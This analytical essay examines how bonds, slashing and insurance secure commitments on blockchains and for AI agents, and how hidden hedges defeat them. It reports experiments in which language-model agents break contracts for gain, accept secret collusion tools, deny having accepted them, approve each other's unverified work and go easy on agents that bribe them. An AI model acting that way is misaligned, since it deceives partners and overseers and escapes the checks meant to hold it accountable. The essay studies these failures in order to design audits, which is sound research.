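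At the time, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets, far more than the $11 billion. Deb and colleagues argue that an attacker could take only a small part of those assets. When the ledger changes, both sides of a trade made entirely on the chain go back to where they started. The attacker gains only if somebody has done something irreversible in return, such as paying out dollars, and an exchange can protect itself by waiting until a rival version of the ledger could no longer be accepted.

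### Selling the slashed stake as insurance

Slashing normally destroys the confiscated stake without compensating the victims. Deb and colleagues propose selling claims on that stake in advance, as insurance. An exchange that doesn't want to wait buys cover at an auction, early enough that an attack can't also reverse the purchase. Validators collect the premiums. If they sign conflicting blocks, a fixed fraction of their slashed stake goes to policyholders and the software destroys the rest. The auction never sells more cover than the slashed stakes could pay, so unlike car insurance, it doesn't rely on most customers not making claims.

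The paper describes this insurance as free of moral hazard, because nobody can claim without proof that a validator broke the rules. This prevents invented claims, but a validator could still insure against its own breach under another name. Suppose 80% of a slashed stake goes to policyholders and the rest is destroyed. A validator that staked 100 and bought all the cover on it would get 80 back after a breach, losing only 20 plus the premium. Deb and colleagues consider a similar attacker, who buys up the insurance to shut out honest users, and they rely on the destroyed part of the stake to make this costly. Only that part works as a bond against a validator that insures itself, so paying more of the stake to victims weakens the deterrent.

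### A short position larger than the deposit

Even without insurance, a validator can profit from its own breach by betting against the currency. In a short sale, a trader borrows coins, sells them, later buys back the same number and returns them, keeping the difference if the price has fallen.

Suppose a validator has a stake worth 100 and sells short another 300 worth of the same currency. It then commits a breach that costs it the whole stake but lowers the price by 40%. It buys the currency back for 180, gains 120 on the short sale, and ends up 20 ahead. A larger stake doesn't prevent this if the validator can enlarge its short position in proportion.

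*SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain security, gives a formula for the profit of an attacker who keeps its own coins while they lose value. The profit is the fall in price multiplied by the difference between what the attacker borrowed and what it owns, which is 0.4 × (300 − 100) = 80 here. Slashing reduces this profit to 20. If the price falls by 40%, a stake of 100 deters only validators whose short positions are below 250.

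Anyone selling a hedge on a particular agent's bond has to wonder why the agent wants it. Someone who shorts a popular currency doesn't face this suspicion, because many people trade it for their own reasons. Whoever bought the 300 worth of coins bears the losses, and those buyers may never have heard of the validator.

The plan's profit of 20 is less than 7% of the position, so borrowing the coins at 20% a year would use it up in four months. Large trades also move the price against the validator. If it sells at an average of 95% of the starting price and buys back at 63% instead of 60%, it gains only 96 on the trade and loses 4 overall.

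The plan also depends on the price falling. If the price sometimes doesn't react at all, the plan is profitable on average only if the 40% drop follows more than five in six breaches. According to Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, the evidence that such attacks crash a currency's price is weak.

Deb and colleagues include bets of this kind in their definition of an attacker's profit, but they calculate its upper limits from only the assets and transactions on the chain. A short position has no such limit, so a chain could satisfy their condition and still be worth attacking.

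### Stakes that a depositor can borrow against or sell

A locked stake can't earn money elsewhere, so blockchain projects have created tokens that let depositors use its value while it stays locked. *Why Stake When You Can Borrow?* (Chitra and Evans, 2020) describes a validator that locks up 1,000 coins and receives 750 synthetic coins against them. It can sell these, but has to return 750 to recover its stake. If it sells them at face value and then loses the whole stake through a breach, it is only 250 worse off, and the holders of the synthetic coins bear the rest of the loss. At the same ratio, a validator with a stake of 100 would have only 25 at risk, and a short position of about 63 would cover that if the price fell by 40%.

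Chitra and Evans study how these tokens affect the system as a whole. They start from the risk that validators will withdraw their stakes when lending the coins pays better, which would make the chain cheaper to attack. Borrowing against a stake gives validators a reason to leave it in place. They model how stakes become concentrated among a few holders and what returns validators earn on a mix of staked, lent and borrowed coins, and check the results with simulated traders.

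It finds a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe use. Under some conditions the tokens spread stakes more evenly but destroy a significant part of the money supply, and only a narrow range of settings balances the two effects. Wealth concentration and average returns don't show whether a particular validator still has enough to lose after cashing out three quarters of its stake.

Liquid staking separates the stake from the decision even further. Users deposit coins with a pool, which gives them a tradable token and has operators run the validators. A user who sells the token no longer bears the risk of slashing, and the operators vote with other people's coins. Unless the pool requires operators to add their own coins, slashing punishes only people who had no part in the breach. According to Yang and colleagues, pools and liquid staking have held about half of Ethereum's stake since the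 chain adopted proof of stake in 2022.

An attacker can also bet against these tokens. Yang and colleagues compared the earnings of six pools with the later prices of their tokens, measured in ether, over 1,000 days. Higher earnings tended to precede higher returns over the next 180 days, with correlations from 0.11 for Mantle to 0.65 for Coinbase. In their simulations, an attacker with 20% of all stake could reduce the block production of another pool of the same size by about 8.3%. Shorting the victim's token was then profitable more than half the time for three of the pools.

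This attacker gives up some of its own block income instead of its deposit, so the short position only has to cover a small loss. But the simulations assume that prices would respond to sabotage as they did to ordinary changes in earnings, and the data show only that earnings and prices moved together. An attacker would also need a fifth of Ethereum's stake, which is worth billions of dollars.

### When offenders control the penalty

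A penalty deters attackers only if it takes effect before they can cash out. Budish and colleagues prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no protocol can guarantee to punish an attacker with a third or more of the resources. Such an attacker can send conflicting messages to two parts of the network and sell its stake before they compare them. Slashing can work if delays have a known limit, honest validators stay active and the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake. Ethereum makes validators wait a long time to withdraw partly so that there is time to slash them first.

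*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, September 2026) challenges another part of the usual argument. Slashing is supposed to stop attackers from finding each other, because a validator that signs conflicting blocks to see who will join has already incriminated itself. In the paper's model, validators can first declare their willingness to attack without breaking a rule. They act only if the group is large enough to approve conflicting blocks by itself and keep the penalties out of the ledger until its members have withdrawn their stakes. If too few join, the validators who declared themselves willing lose nothing.

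Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that this plan is an equilibrium for any positive gain, however small compared with the stakes. The size of the deposit doesn't affect the calculation because nobody who follows the plan loses it. The plan still works if the chain rewards validators for reporting each other, as long as members put down a further deposit that outweighs the reward.

The group needs more power than the attack alone requires. If a block needs two thirds of the votes to be approved, the group would need about two thirds of the stake, and Budish and colleagues' protocol offers no guarantee at that level either. The proof also assumes that the group's transactions go through on time and that every member shares in the gain. It covers only penalties that the chain's own software applies, so a court or a community vote to restart the chain could still punish the attackers.

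The model also leaves out any fall in the currency's price. Even if slashing fails and a member recovers its stake of 100, it would lose 40 if the price fell by 40%, which might be enough to keep it honest. But a side bet could remove this deterrent, because a short position of 100 would cancel the loss.

A bank can seize a borrower's collateral because the borrower doesn't run the bank. Bonds for AI agents will similarly be safer if the agents that post them don't run the system that collects the penalties.

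### Collateral for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would back the conduct of AI agents with money. Two hold deposits in ether or in a currency pegged to the dollar. One agent's breach would hardly move the price of either, so shorting the deposit currency wouldn't pay. A provider with its own token or listed shares could still bet against them.

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and releasing money when an agent does a job. In their example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The user puts the fee in escrow, and the agent's provider receives it only after an evaluator approves the result. Because the agent also has to handle the $10, an underwriter offers to insure that money. The user pays a $0.20 premium, and the provider locks up $1 as collateral. If the agent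 loses the money in a way the policy covers, the underwriter compensates the user and the provider forfeits its collateral.

The user is well protected, but the provider has little at stake. If the provider stole the $10, it would forfeit the $1 and not earn the $2 fee. Unless the underwriter could recover the rest, the provider would end up $9 better off than if it had never taken the job, and $7 better off than if it had done the job honestly at no cost to itself.

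Hua, Peng and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium just covered the underwriter's expected loss, 45% of users bought insurance and the average user's loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up in debt. At double that premium, 13% of users bought insurance and the average user's loss fell by 24%.

Each simulated provider had a fixed failure rate, so collateral could prevent failures only by blocking risky jobs, not by making providers more careful. The simulation therefore doesn't show what happens when a hedge makes a provider less careful. None of the actions defined in the standard requires a provider or user to declare other cover for the same loss, although an underwriter could ask about it before approving a job.

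*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system for handling damage that can be repaired and measured, such as an agent deleting too much of a database. The agent's operator locks up a dollar-pegged bond. After a failure, the system first tries to restore the data, then uses the bond to pay the customer for any remaining damage. In tests with artificial failures, this halved the uncompensated harm compared with permission checks and repair alone. Ordinary escrow run by a company did equally well, so the blockchain's advantage is that neither side has to trust the company.

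The Recourse vault checks that a bond covers every open claim plus the largest possible claim from the next action, which stops an operator from promising the same money twice within the vault. But it allows an outside guarantor to post the bond. The operator then loses nothing directly when its agent fails, and its incentive to be careful depends on whether the guarantor can recover the money from it. This is a hedge, though one done openly, and the vault's checks don't cover any further insurance the operator buys elsewhere.

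Hua and colleagues (a different Hua) propose verifiable agent insurance, in which a provider sets aside a reserve to compensate users for broken promises. The reserve might be 1 ether, for example, with a payout of 0.1 ether for each proven violation. A user who files a claim puts down a bond, which goes to the provider if an independent verifier rejects the claim. Besides running benchmarks, the team tested 16 claims on a live blockchain, where recording a session cost less than one cent.

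The reserve deters agents from breaking some promises much more than others. With the original records and the same language model, the system detected 94% of successful attacks in one benchmark but only 16% of customer-service runs with violations. At a 16% detection rate, a bond would have to exceed 12 to outweigh a gain of 2 from breaking a promise.

The payout in this scheme is fixed, whatever the user lost. A user whose other insurance covers the same harm could collect twice and would then welcome a breach, much like a lender who has insured a loan for more than it is worth. Hua and colleagues accept that users may provoke violations to get paid, because they think an agent should keep its promises even when provoked. They also suggest that restaking, in which one deposit backs several services, could make reserves cheaper. But restaking could leave several partners relying on the same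 money.

### Insurance that an owner already has

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a conventional insurance market. Businesses that build or use agents would pay premiums, and insurers would cover those businesses' own losses and their liability to people their agents harm. The plan has eight parts, including shared data on incidents, safety standards and clearer contracts. The paper does not test the system as a whole.

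As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent coverage": older policies for risks such as cyberattacks or professional mistakes that may also cover an agent's failures, though insurers didn't price them for that. This matters to anyone relying on an agent's bond, because the owner may have a hedge that it never set out to buy. This kind of hedge comes closest to Li's model of hidden weakness.

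Silent coverage may still do less damage than a deliberate hedge. A policy might not reimburse a forfeited bond, and insurers commonly refuse to pay for harm a customer causes on purpose. But when an agent sends worthless sales figures, an insurer may struggle to tell whether the owner intended that or the software made a mistake.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers cover AI explicitly and that regulators set a date for ending silent coverage. This would help insurers notice when two policies cover the same loss, though an agent's partner would still need access to the policies to do the same.

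Insurance can also make customers more careful if the insurer watches them. Under the blueprint, insurers would base premiums partly on tests of each agent and monitor agents with data from the companies that supply the models. The blueprint cites the history of factory insurance, in which insurers sent out inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and clearer liability rules probably contributed too. An insurer of AI agents would have a similar reason to prevent losses it covers, but no direct reason to prevent a breach that harms only an uninsured partner.

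## Experiments with language-model agents

No published experiment appears to have given AI agents both a binding contract and a private way to offset the loss from breaking it. Researchers have studied these two parts separately. Some let language models make agreements, with or without enforcement, and others offer them secret deals. Researchers have also studied how agents trade. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 buy and sell claims on an event about which each has private evidence, but the experiment is about forecasting rather than promises between traders. Any prediction about hedged agents therefore has to combine results from experiments designed for other purposes.

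### Promises that nobody enforces

If a hedge fully offsets a bond, the agent faces the same payoffs as if it had made an unenforced promise, minus the hedge's premium. Experiments with unenforced promises therefore suggest how a hedged agent might behave.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game called CT-Bench to study commitments between agents. Two players cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the square's colour for each step. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green ones. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores nothing. The players can agree to supply chips for some of each other's later steps, but when such a step comes up, the player that promised the chip can keep it.

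Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On average, they failed to keep 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A player can fail to pay because it has run out of chips, so not every failure was necessarily a choice. But models facing the same rules behaved so differently that a partner who knew an agent's payoffs exactly would still want to know which model it was dealing with.

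These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three stronger ones, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, in a longer deal. A caterer delivers dishes over several weeks, a customer pays in instalments, and nobody enforces the contract. Each model played one side against a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. When instructed to maximise their own gain, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

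GPT-5.6 Sol had the 90% rate when it acted as a customer. It typically waited until it had all the goods and then withheld the last payment, which left it about 6% better off than a program that honoured the contract. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers', whose deliveries could also fall short by accident. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make the models more reliable.

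The breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompt forbade the models to break the contract first or described incentives such as future dealings with the same partner. An owner who wants its agent to keep a hedged commitment may therefore only need to tell it to. But an owner who bought the hedge to profit from a breach has no reason to give that instruction, and the partner usually can't see the prompt.

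### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Wyse and colleagues also let the players in CT-Bench negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, the players agree on the squares for which each will supply the other's chip. A separate language model turns the agreement into structured data that the game can execute, and both players have to approve it. When a player reaches one of those squares, the game automatically takes the chip from the other player. A player that no longer has the chip it owes scores zero.

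With these coded contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help to finish, that player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's hardly changed. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player failed to spot routes that a contract could have opened, and settled for an even exchange.

Contracts in ordinary language did less well. The game kept the transcript of the negotiation, and a judge model read it at every turn to decide whether it covered the next move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with a coded one. The players had promised each other about as many squares as under coded contracts, roughly 1.3 each, which wasn't quite enough to finish without further deals. But they proposed only 1.4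 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 under coded contracts. When they turned down a deal, they nearly always argued that the contract had made it unnecessary.

For these figures, each model played each board once under each type of contract, except that GPT-4.1 played every board five times. The differences between contract types are averages over many boards and six models, so they are more reliable than any single model's result.

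No outsider can pay a player in CT-Bench, but the rules show where a side bet could do damage. The coded contract mostly fixes the action. An agent could still get out of it by spending the chips it owes, but it would forfeit its whole score, which is 70 points if both players finish by a shortest route and share the costs equally. Breaking the contract would be worthwhile only if an outside payment exceeded the forfeited score. Another kind of contract, in which a player promises its partner up to 20 of its own points if the player reaches the goal, is easier to undermine. The promise gives the partner a reason to help, but a bet that paid the partner more than the promised points if the player failed would remove that reason.

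*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about contributing to a public good, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, played one another in every combination.

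In the unmodified games, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. The researchers changed the games in several ways. With repetition, the same players meet again and again. With reputation, players change partners but can see each new partner's record. With mediation, a player can hand over its move to a mediator that follows a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone has delegated. With contracts, players must pay each other amounts that depend on their moves. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

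In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

| Change to the game | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
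| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators did best from the start, and reputation did worst, which suggests that reputation is a poor substitute for a bond. The agents usually justified their choices by their own gain and by what a rational opponent would do. They apparently cooperated because the mechanism made it in their interest, and a hedge can remove that incentive.

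Tewolde and colleagues' setup rules out hedges because contract payments go only from one player to another and add up to zero. But in their Prisoner's Dilemma, a small outside payment could undermine a contract. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, so a private claim that nets a player more than 0.5 for defecting would make defecting better again. A partner that cooperated would still receive the 1.5, whereas a retailer whose partner forfeits a bond to a neutral holder receives nothing.

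In 81% of cases, the contracts that agents proposed for this game made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner did. Such contracts are enough when no money can come from outside the game, but even a small hedge may make defecting the better choice. A mediator is harder to undermine because it makes the move itself once an agent has delegated. A bet could affect only the decision to delegate, much as it can affect only which program an owner submits.

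### How closely agents follow the payoffs

Calculations about hedging assume that an agent notices when its payoffs change and acts accordingly. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, using contracts that differ only in whether they allow a way out.

A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. Nobody else wants the product, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing and the seller will accept. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product. One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase at 15. If the buyer has no other way to get the product, it will pay 15 for an adapted one and refuse an unadapted one, so the seller gains 7 by adapting. But if the buyer can ignore the option and make its own offer,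 the option doesn't protect the seller.

The table shows how often the seller adapted. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, and the agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Contract | Human pairs | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option that the buyer can ignore | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option with no way around it | 90.9% | 100% |

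People invested more under a contract that gave them no real protection, possibly because it shaped what each side felt entitled to. The agents ignored the contract, and one seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

The sellers' decisions reflected more than a rule of thumb about which contracts to trust. When the researchers changed the option price so that a simple rule favoured adapting but the full calculation did not, 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt. Removing the instruction to maximise profit made almost no difference.

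The agents also followed the payoffs when a contract made things worse. If the seller sets the final price, it can charge 22 for an adapted product and 10 for an unadapted one. Adapting costs 8, so it leaves the seller with 14 instead of 10. Without a contract, every seller adapted. If the buyer also holds an option to buy at 15, it will use the option on an adapted product, so adapting earns the seller only 7. With the option, no seller adapted.

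An agent that reads a contract this closely would probably also notice when a hedge makes defecting profitable. The executives who hedged only about 30% of their holdings, when theory predicted all or nothing, may therefore be a poor guide to how such agents would behave. But the way out of the commitment was written in the contract, where both agents could see it, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent this careful would act if it could only suspect that its partner had hedged.

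### Whether agents accept a secret advantage

An agent might be able to calculate the value of a hedge and still refuse it because the deal is secret or unfair. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested this reluctance in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a card game, players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, they collect apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. An agent could accept either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and the agent was free to refuse.

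Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused both every time. But when the offer left out the words about unfairness and opponents, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted this neutral version. When the offer instead raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%.

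Someone selling a hedge would have no reason to call it unfair and would probably present it as ordinary insurance or risk management. That is closer to the neutral wording, which no model reliably refused. Asking an agent about its deals might not help much either, since some of the newer models denied accepting a tool when only their public report was visible.

An accepted offer did not always lead to an alliance, because the chosen partner had to agree as well. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. A hedge also needs a willing counterparty, so buyers' agents that are eager to hedge may rarely succeed if sellers' agents are choosier.

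Zeng and Rudzicz tested what happened after acceptance with only four small models and three runs per condition. In Liar's Bar, the rate at which allies challenged claims fell from 98% to 31% when they had a private channel. They shared their cards in about 80% of messages and agreed not to challenge each other in about 74%. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. Larger models might use such a channel better or decide against using it more often.

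Unlike a hedge, a secret channel has no premium and doesn't pay either player for breaking a promise. It helps two players coordinate, and the players in these games had made no promises to the others. The offer of a channel also seemed to come from the game's designer. Without wording to that effect, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100% to 52%. Models may be warier of a stranger who offers to pay them for breaking a promise.

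### Paying the agent that sets the fine

The bribery game in *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to combining a penalty with a private payment. The study ran 4,320 games, each with five agents and 15 rounds. In every round, each agent gets 10 points and can contribute some to a common pool, which grows and benefits everyone equally. One agent acts as leader and can fine the others. In some versions, the others can also send the leader payments with private messages.

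Suppose each point contributed returns half a point to every player. An agent that contributes nothing ends up 5 points better off than if it had contributed everything, so a fine of 6 would deter it. If a bribe of 1 persuades the leader to drop the fine, the agent comes out 4 points ahead. Dropping the fine is equivalent to the private refund that a bond holder could offer, except that the agent pays for it directly.

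Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered bribes, even when the leaders were instructed to put the group's earnings first. Leaders could take a bribe and still fine the agent that paid it, so they chose to be lenient. In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, members rarely offered bribes, but the leaders fined so poorly that they wasted part of the gains from cooperation. An AI agent that holds bonds and judges breaches might also be lenient toward agents that bribe it.

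Making past contributions, offers and fines public had mixed effects. When one agent persistently contributed nothing and sent the leader a minimal bribe, disclosure significantly reduced the group's earnings. Members who could see someone escape punishment with a small bribe may have decided that contributing was pointless.

The game still doesn't capture the whole problem, because the members never sign an agreement to contribute and the bribe works by changing the leader's decision. A hedge bought from an outsider would leave the fine in place and refund it afterwards, so even an incorruptible leader couldn't prevent the refund.

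In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme to deter collusion among robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Each agent puts down a deposit that it can lose for colluding, and any agent that reports a conspiracy gets a reward. They warn that conspirators could demand collateral from their own members. A member that informs on the group would lose its collateral, and the group could use the pooled collateral to compensate members whom the system penalises. The pool would then discourage members from informing and also hedge them against losing their official deposits.

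In simulations and tests with physical robots, Liu and colleagues found that their scheme suppressed collusion and that the system performed about as well as one without colluders. This overall result doesn't show how large a pool the scheme could withstand. The scheme depends on an informer's reward being worth more than the collateral the informer gives up, so wealthier conspirators would be harder to break apart.

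### Whether a secret arrangement outlasts its reward

If a partner finds a hedge and has it cancelled, the agent's payoffs return to what they were, but its behaviour may not. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had made a habit of breaking a rule together, then removed their reason for doing so.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each check a piece of code and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rule lets them accept only after reading the complete log, but logs have at least 2,000 characters and each message can have only 200, so agents that follow the rule always reject. Correct verdicts earn 10 points, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting, so pairs tend to start accepting based on a summary. Once both agents had done this in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history. He collected 15 such pairs for each of three models and let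 them continue under various conditions. The figures show how often both agents kept accepting.

| What changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting cost 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Accepting cost 10 points, and a message named the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
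| Both agents lost their memory and the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither ending the reward nor the unexplained penalty had a statistically significant effect in any model. Naming the violation had a large effect only on GPT-6 Luna. When there was no reward, replacing one agent with a fresh one stopped the joint violations because the new agent followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the joint violations often returned. In GPT-6 Luna, this happened within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents.

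These results seem to contradict the near-perfect calculation that Yao and colleagues observed, but the penalty here was weak. A correct verdict earned 10 points, so a 10-point penalty only cancelled the gain from accepting sound work, and an agent lost little by continuing. When the reward stopped altogether, an agent lost no points by accepting. A retailer's agent that lost its hedge would forfeit a bond of 3 for every breach, a much stronger reason to stop.

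The rule was also impossible to follow, and Cahyono considers the agents' first departures from it a reasonable adaptation. When he lifted the limit on messages and planted faulty work, the agents read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Only 9 of the 45 pairs had made an explicit, secret deal to accept each other's work, and the rest had drifted into it. He tried to repeat the experiment with two sellers setting prices and with an auction, which would have been closer to a financial side deal. Neither pilot gave a usable result. Fresh agents in those markets didn't start out competing, so he couldn't tell a persistent habit from how the agents would have behaved anyway.

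Differences in memory may also matter. The sellers in the option experiment read the rules and decided once, with no history to draw on. The code checkers had a record of earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, and wiping that record ended the behaviour completely. An agent that finds a hedge described in its instructions is in a position like the sellers', but correcting the payoff may not be enough to stop an agent that has breached under a hedge for months.

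### What a direct test would need

Researchers could use the retailers' game for a direct test. Both agents post a bond of 3, and one is privately offered a claim that pays 2 if it defects, at a price of 0.1 per unit of payout. An agent that maximises its score and trusts its partner to cooperate should buy the claim and defect. The researchers would record whether the agent buys the claim separately from whether it defects, as Zeng and Rudzicz did with accepting and using secret tools. They would also vary the wording, since an agent might buy "cover for a lost deposit" but refuse "a payment for breaking your word".

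Offering agents a hedge could not by itself show that hedging causes breaches, because the agents that buy one may be those that would have defected anyway. Researchers who study executives face the same problem when share prices fall after a hedge. With software agents, researchers can avoid this problem by assigning claims at random. Some agents would hold a claim that pays out if they breach, some would hold a claim with the same cost and average payout on an unrelated event, and the rest would hold nothing. If only the agents with a claim on their own breach defected more often, that would be strong evidence that the hedge was responsible.

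Another group could play without a bond, to check whether a fully hedged agent behaves like one that has made a bare promise. Another could receive the claim at a price of 1, where defecting would still be the better choice. If these agents cooperated, it would suggest that the models handle hedges less exactly than Yao and colleagues found they handle options.

Using real money might change agents' behaviour less than people's, because a model reads about a $3 deposit the same way whether or not the money exists, and its owner bears the loss. Real money would therefore matter most over time, as owners kept the agents that earned more and replaced the others. In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, this kind of selection made cooperation almost universal, but the agents could not buy hedges. If cheap hedges were available and partners could not detect them, the same selection could favour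 agents that bought them.

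## Ways to protect a commitment from hidden positions

An agent can hedge after signing an agreement, so its partner learns more by inspecting its accounts after a breach than at signing. By the time of a breach, the agent has made any hedges it was going to make, and they are paying out money that can be seized.

### Inspecting only after bad results

Bisin and colleagues work out how shareholders should use such inspections when a manager can secretly hedge his pay. In their model, the firm does well or badly, and it is more likely to do well if the manager works hard. He is risk-averse, so he is tempted to insure himself against a bad result and stop working. Once the result is known, shareholders can pay to inspect his trades. If they find a hedge, they can seize what it pays him but cannot otherwise punish him.

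Bisin and colleagues prove that shareholders should never inspect after a good result, because a hedge pays only when the firm does badly. The equivalent in the retailers' game is to inspect an agent only when it has forfeited its bond. If 6.7% of honest agents lose their bonds by mistake and auditors inspect 40% of forfeitures, an honest agent is inspected in fewer than 3% of its deals.

In the paper's numerical example, the manager's hard work raises the chance of a good result from 25% to 75%. If shareholders could see every trade, they would pay him 1.109 after a good result and 0.673 after a bad one. When they can't, they can still use the same contract if they inspect about 39% of bad results, or about one in ten of all results, because a hedge is then such poor value that he doesn't buy one. If they can also cut his pay by 0.02 when they find a hedge, they need to inspect only 21%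 of bad results, and a cut of 0.05 lowers that to about 14%.

If inspections cost too much, shareholders can make the manager's pay steeper instead. With no inspections, the best contract pays 1.121 after a good result and 0.637 after a bad one. Steeper pay exposes the manager to more risk, which gives him more reason to hedge, but it also lowers the income he can guarantee himself by hedging. Sellers in this model price a hedge on the assumption of low effort, which here means a 25% chance of a good result. At those prices, full insurance guarantees him 0.758 under the steeper contract, compared with 0.782 under the flatter one, while his pay for working hard averages 1 under both. That reduction is just enough to keep him working hard.

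In this example, steeper pay does almost as well as inspection. The manager would give up only about 0.6% of his pay to have the flatter contract, so inspections that cost him more than that would not be worthwhile. But this result depends on the sellers of hedges foreseeing that he will stop working once he is hedged. If they priced hedges as if he would keep working, he could lock in pay of 1 under either contract, and steeper pay would not help.

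When shareholders inspect less often than they need to, the best contract also pays the manager less after an inspection, even if it finds nothing. If they inspect 20% of bad results, he gets 0.675 when they don't inspect and 0.627 when they do. A secret hedge pays off only when nobody inspects, so paying him more in those cases makes the hedge's extra money less valuable to him. The lower pay after inspections also gives shareholders a reason to carry out the ones they have announced, though it may lead them to inspect too often.

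### How often auditors would have to catch a retailer's hedge

A seller who charges 0.1 for a hedge on a retailer's bond has not foreseen the breach, so inspection has to do more of the work. Suppose an agent buys a claim that pays h at a price of q per unit, and auditors seize the payout with probability m. Hedging and then defecting on a cooperating partner yields, on average,

5 − 3 + h(1 − m) − qh.

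This is better than the 3 it gets for keeping its word when

h(1 − m − q) > 1.

The necessary chance of seizure depends on how large a claim the agent can buy. At a price of 0.1, it is as follows.

| Largest claim the agent can buy | Chance of seizure that just deters it |
|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 10% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 80% |
| No limit | 90% |

Limits on the size of positions reduce the share of hedges that auditors need to catch. If no agent can hold a claim above 2, that share falls from 90% to 40%. Enforcing the limit also requires audits, because an agent could build a claim of 10 by buying claims of 2 from five sellers, each of whom sees only its own sale.

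Here m is the probability that auditors inspect, find the hedge and recover the money. If they inspect after every breach but find only half the hedges, m cannot exceed 50%, and any claim above 2.5 is still profitable.

A fine deters large claims better if it scales with the payout. With a fixed fine of 3 on top of the seizure, a 16% chance of being caught deters a claim of 2, but deterring a claim of 100 takes an 86% chance. With a fine of twice the payout, a 30% chance would deter claims of every size, provided the agent can pay the fine. A larger bond works like the manager's steeper pay. A bond of 3.8 makes a claim of 2 unprofitable even without audits.

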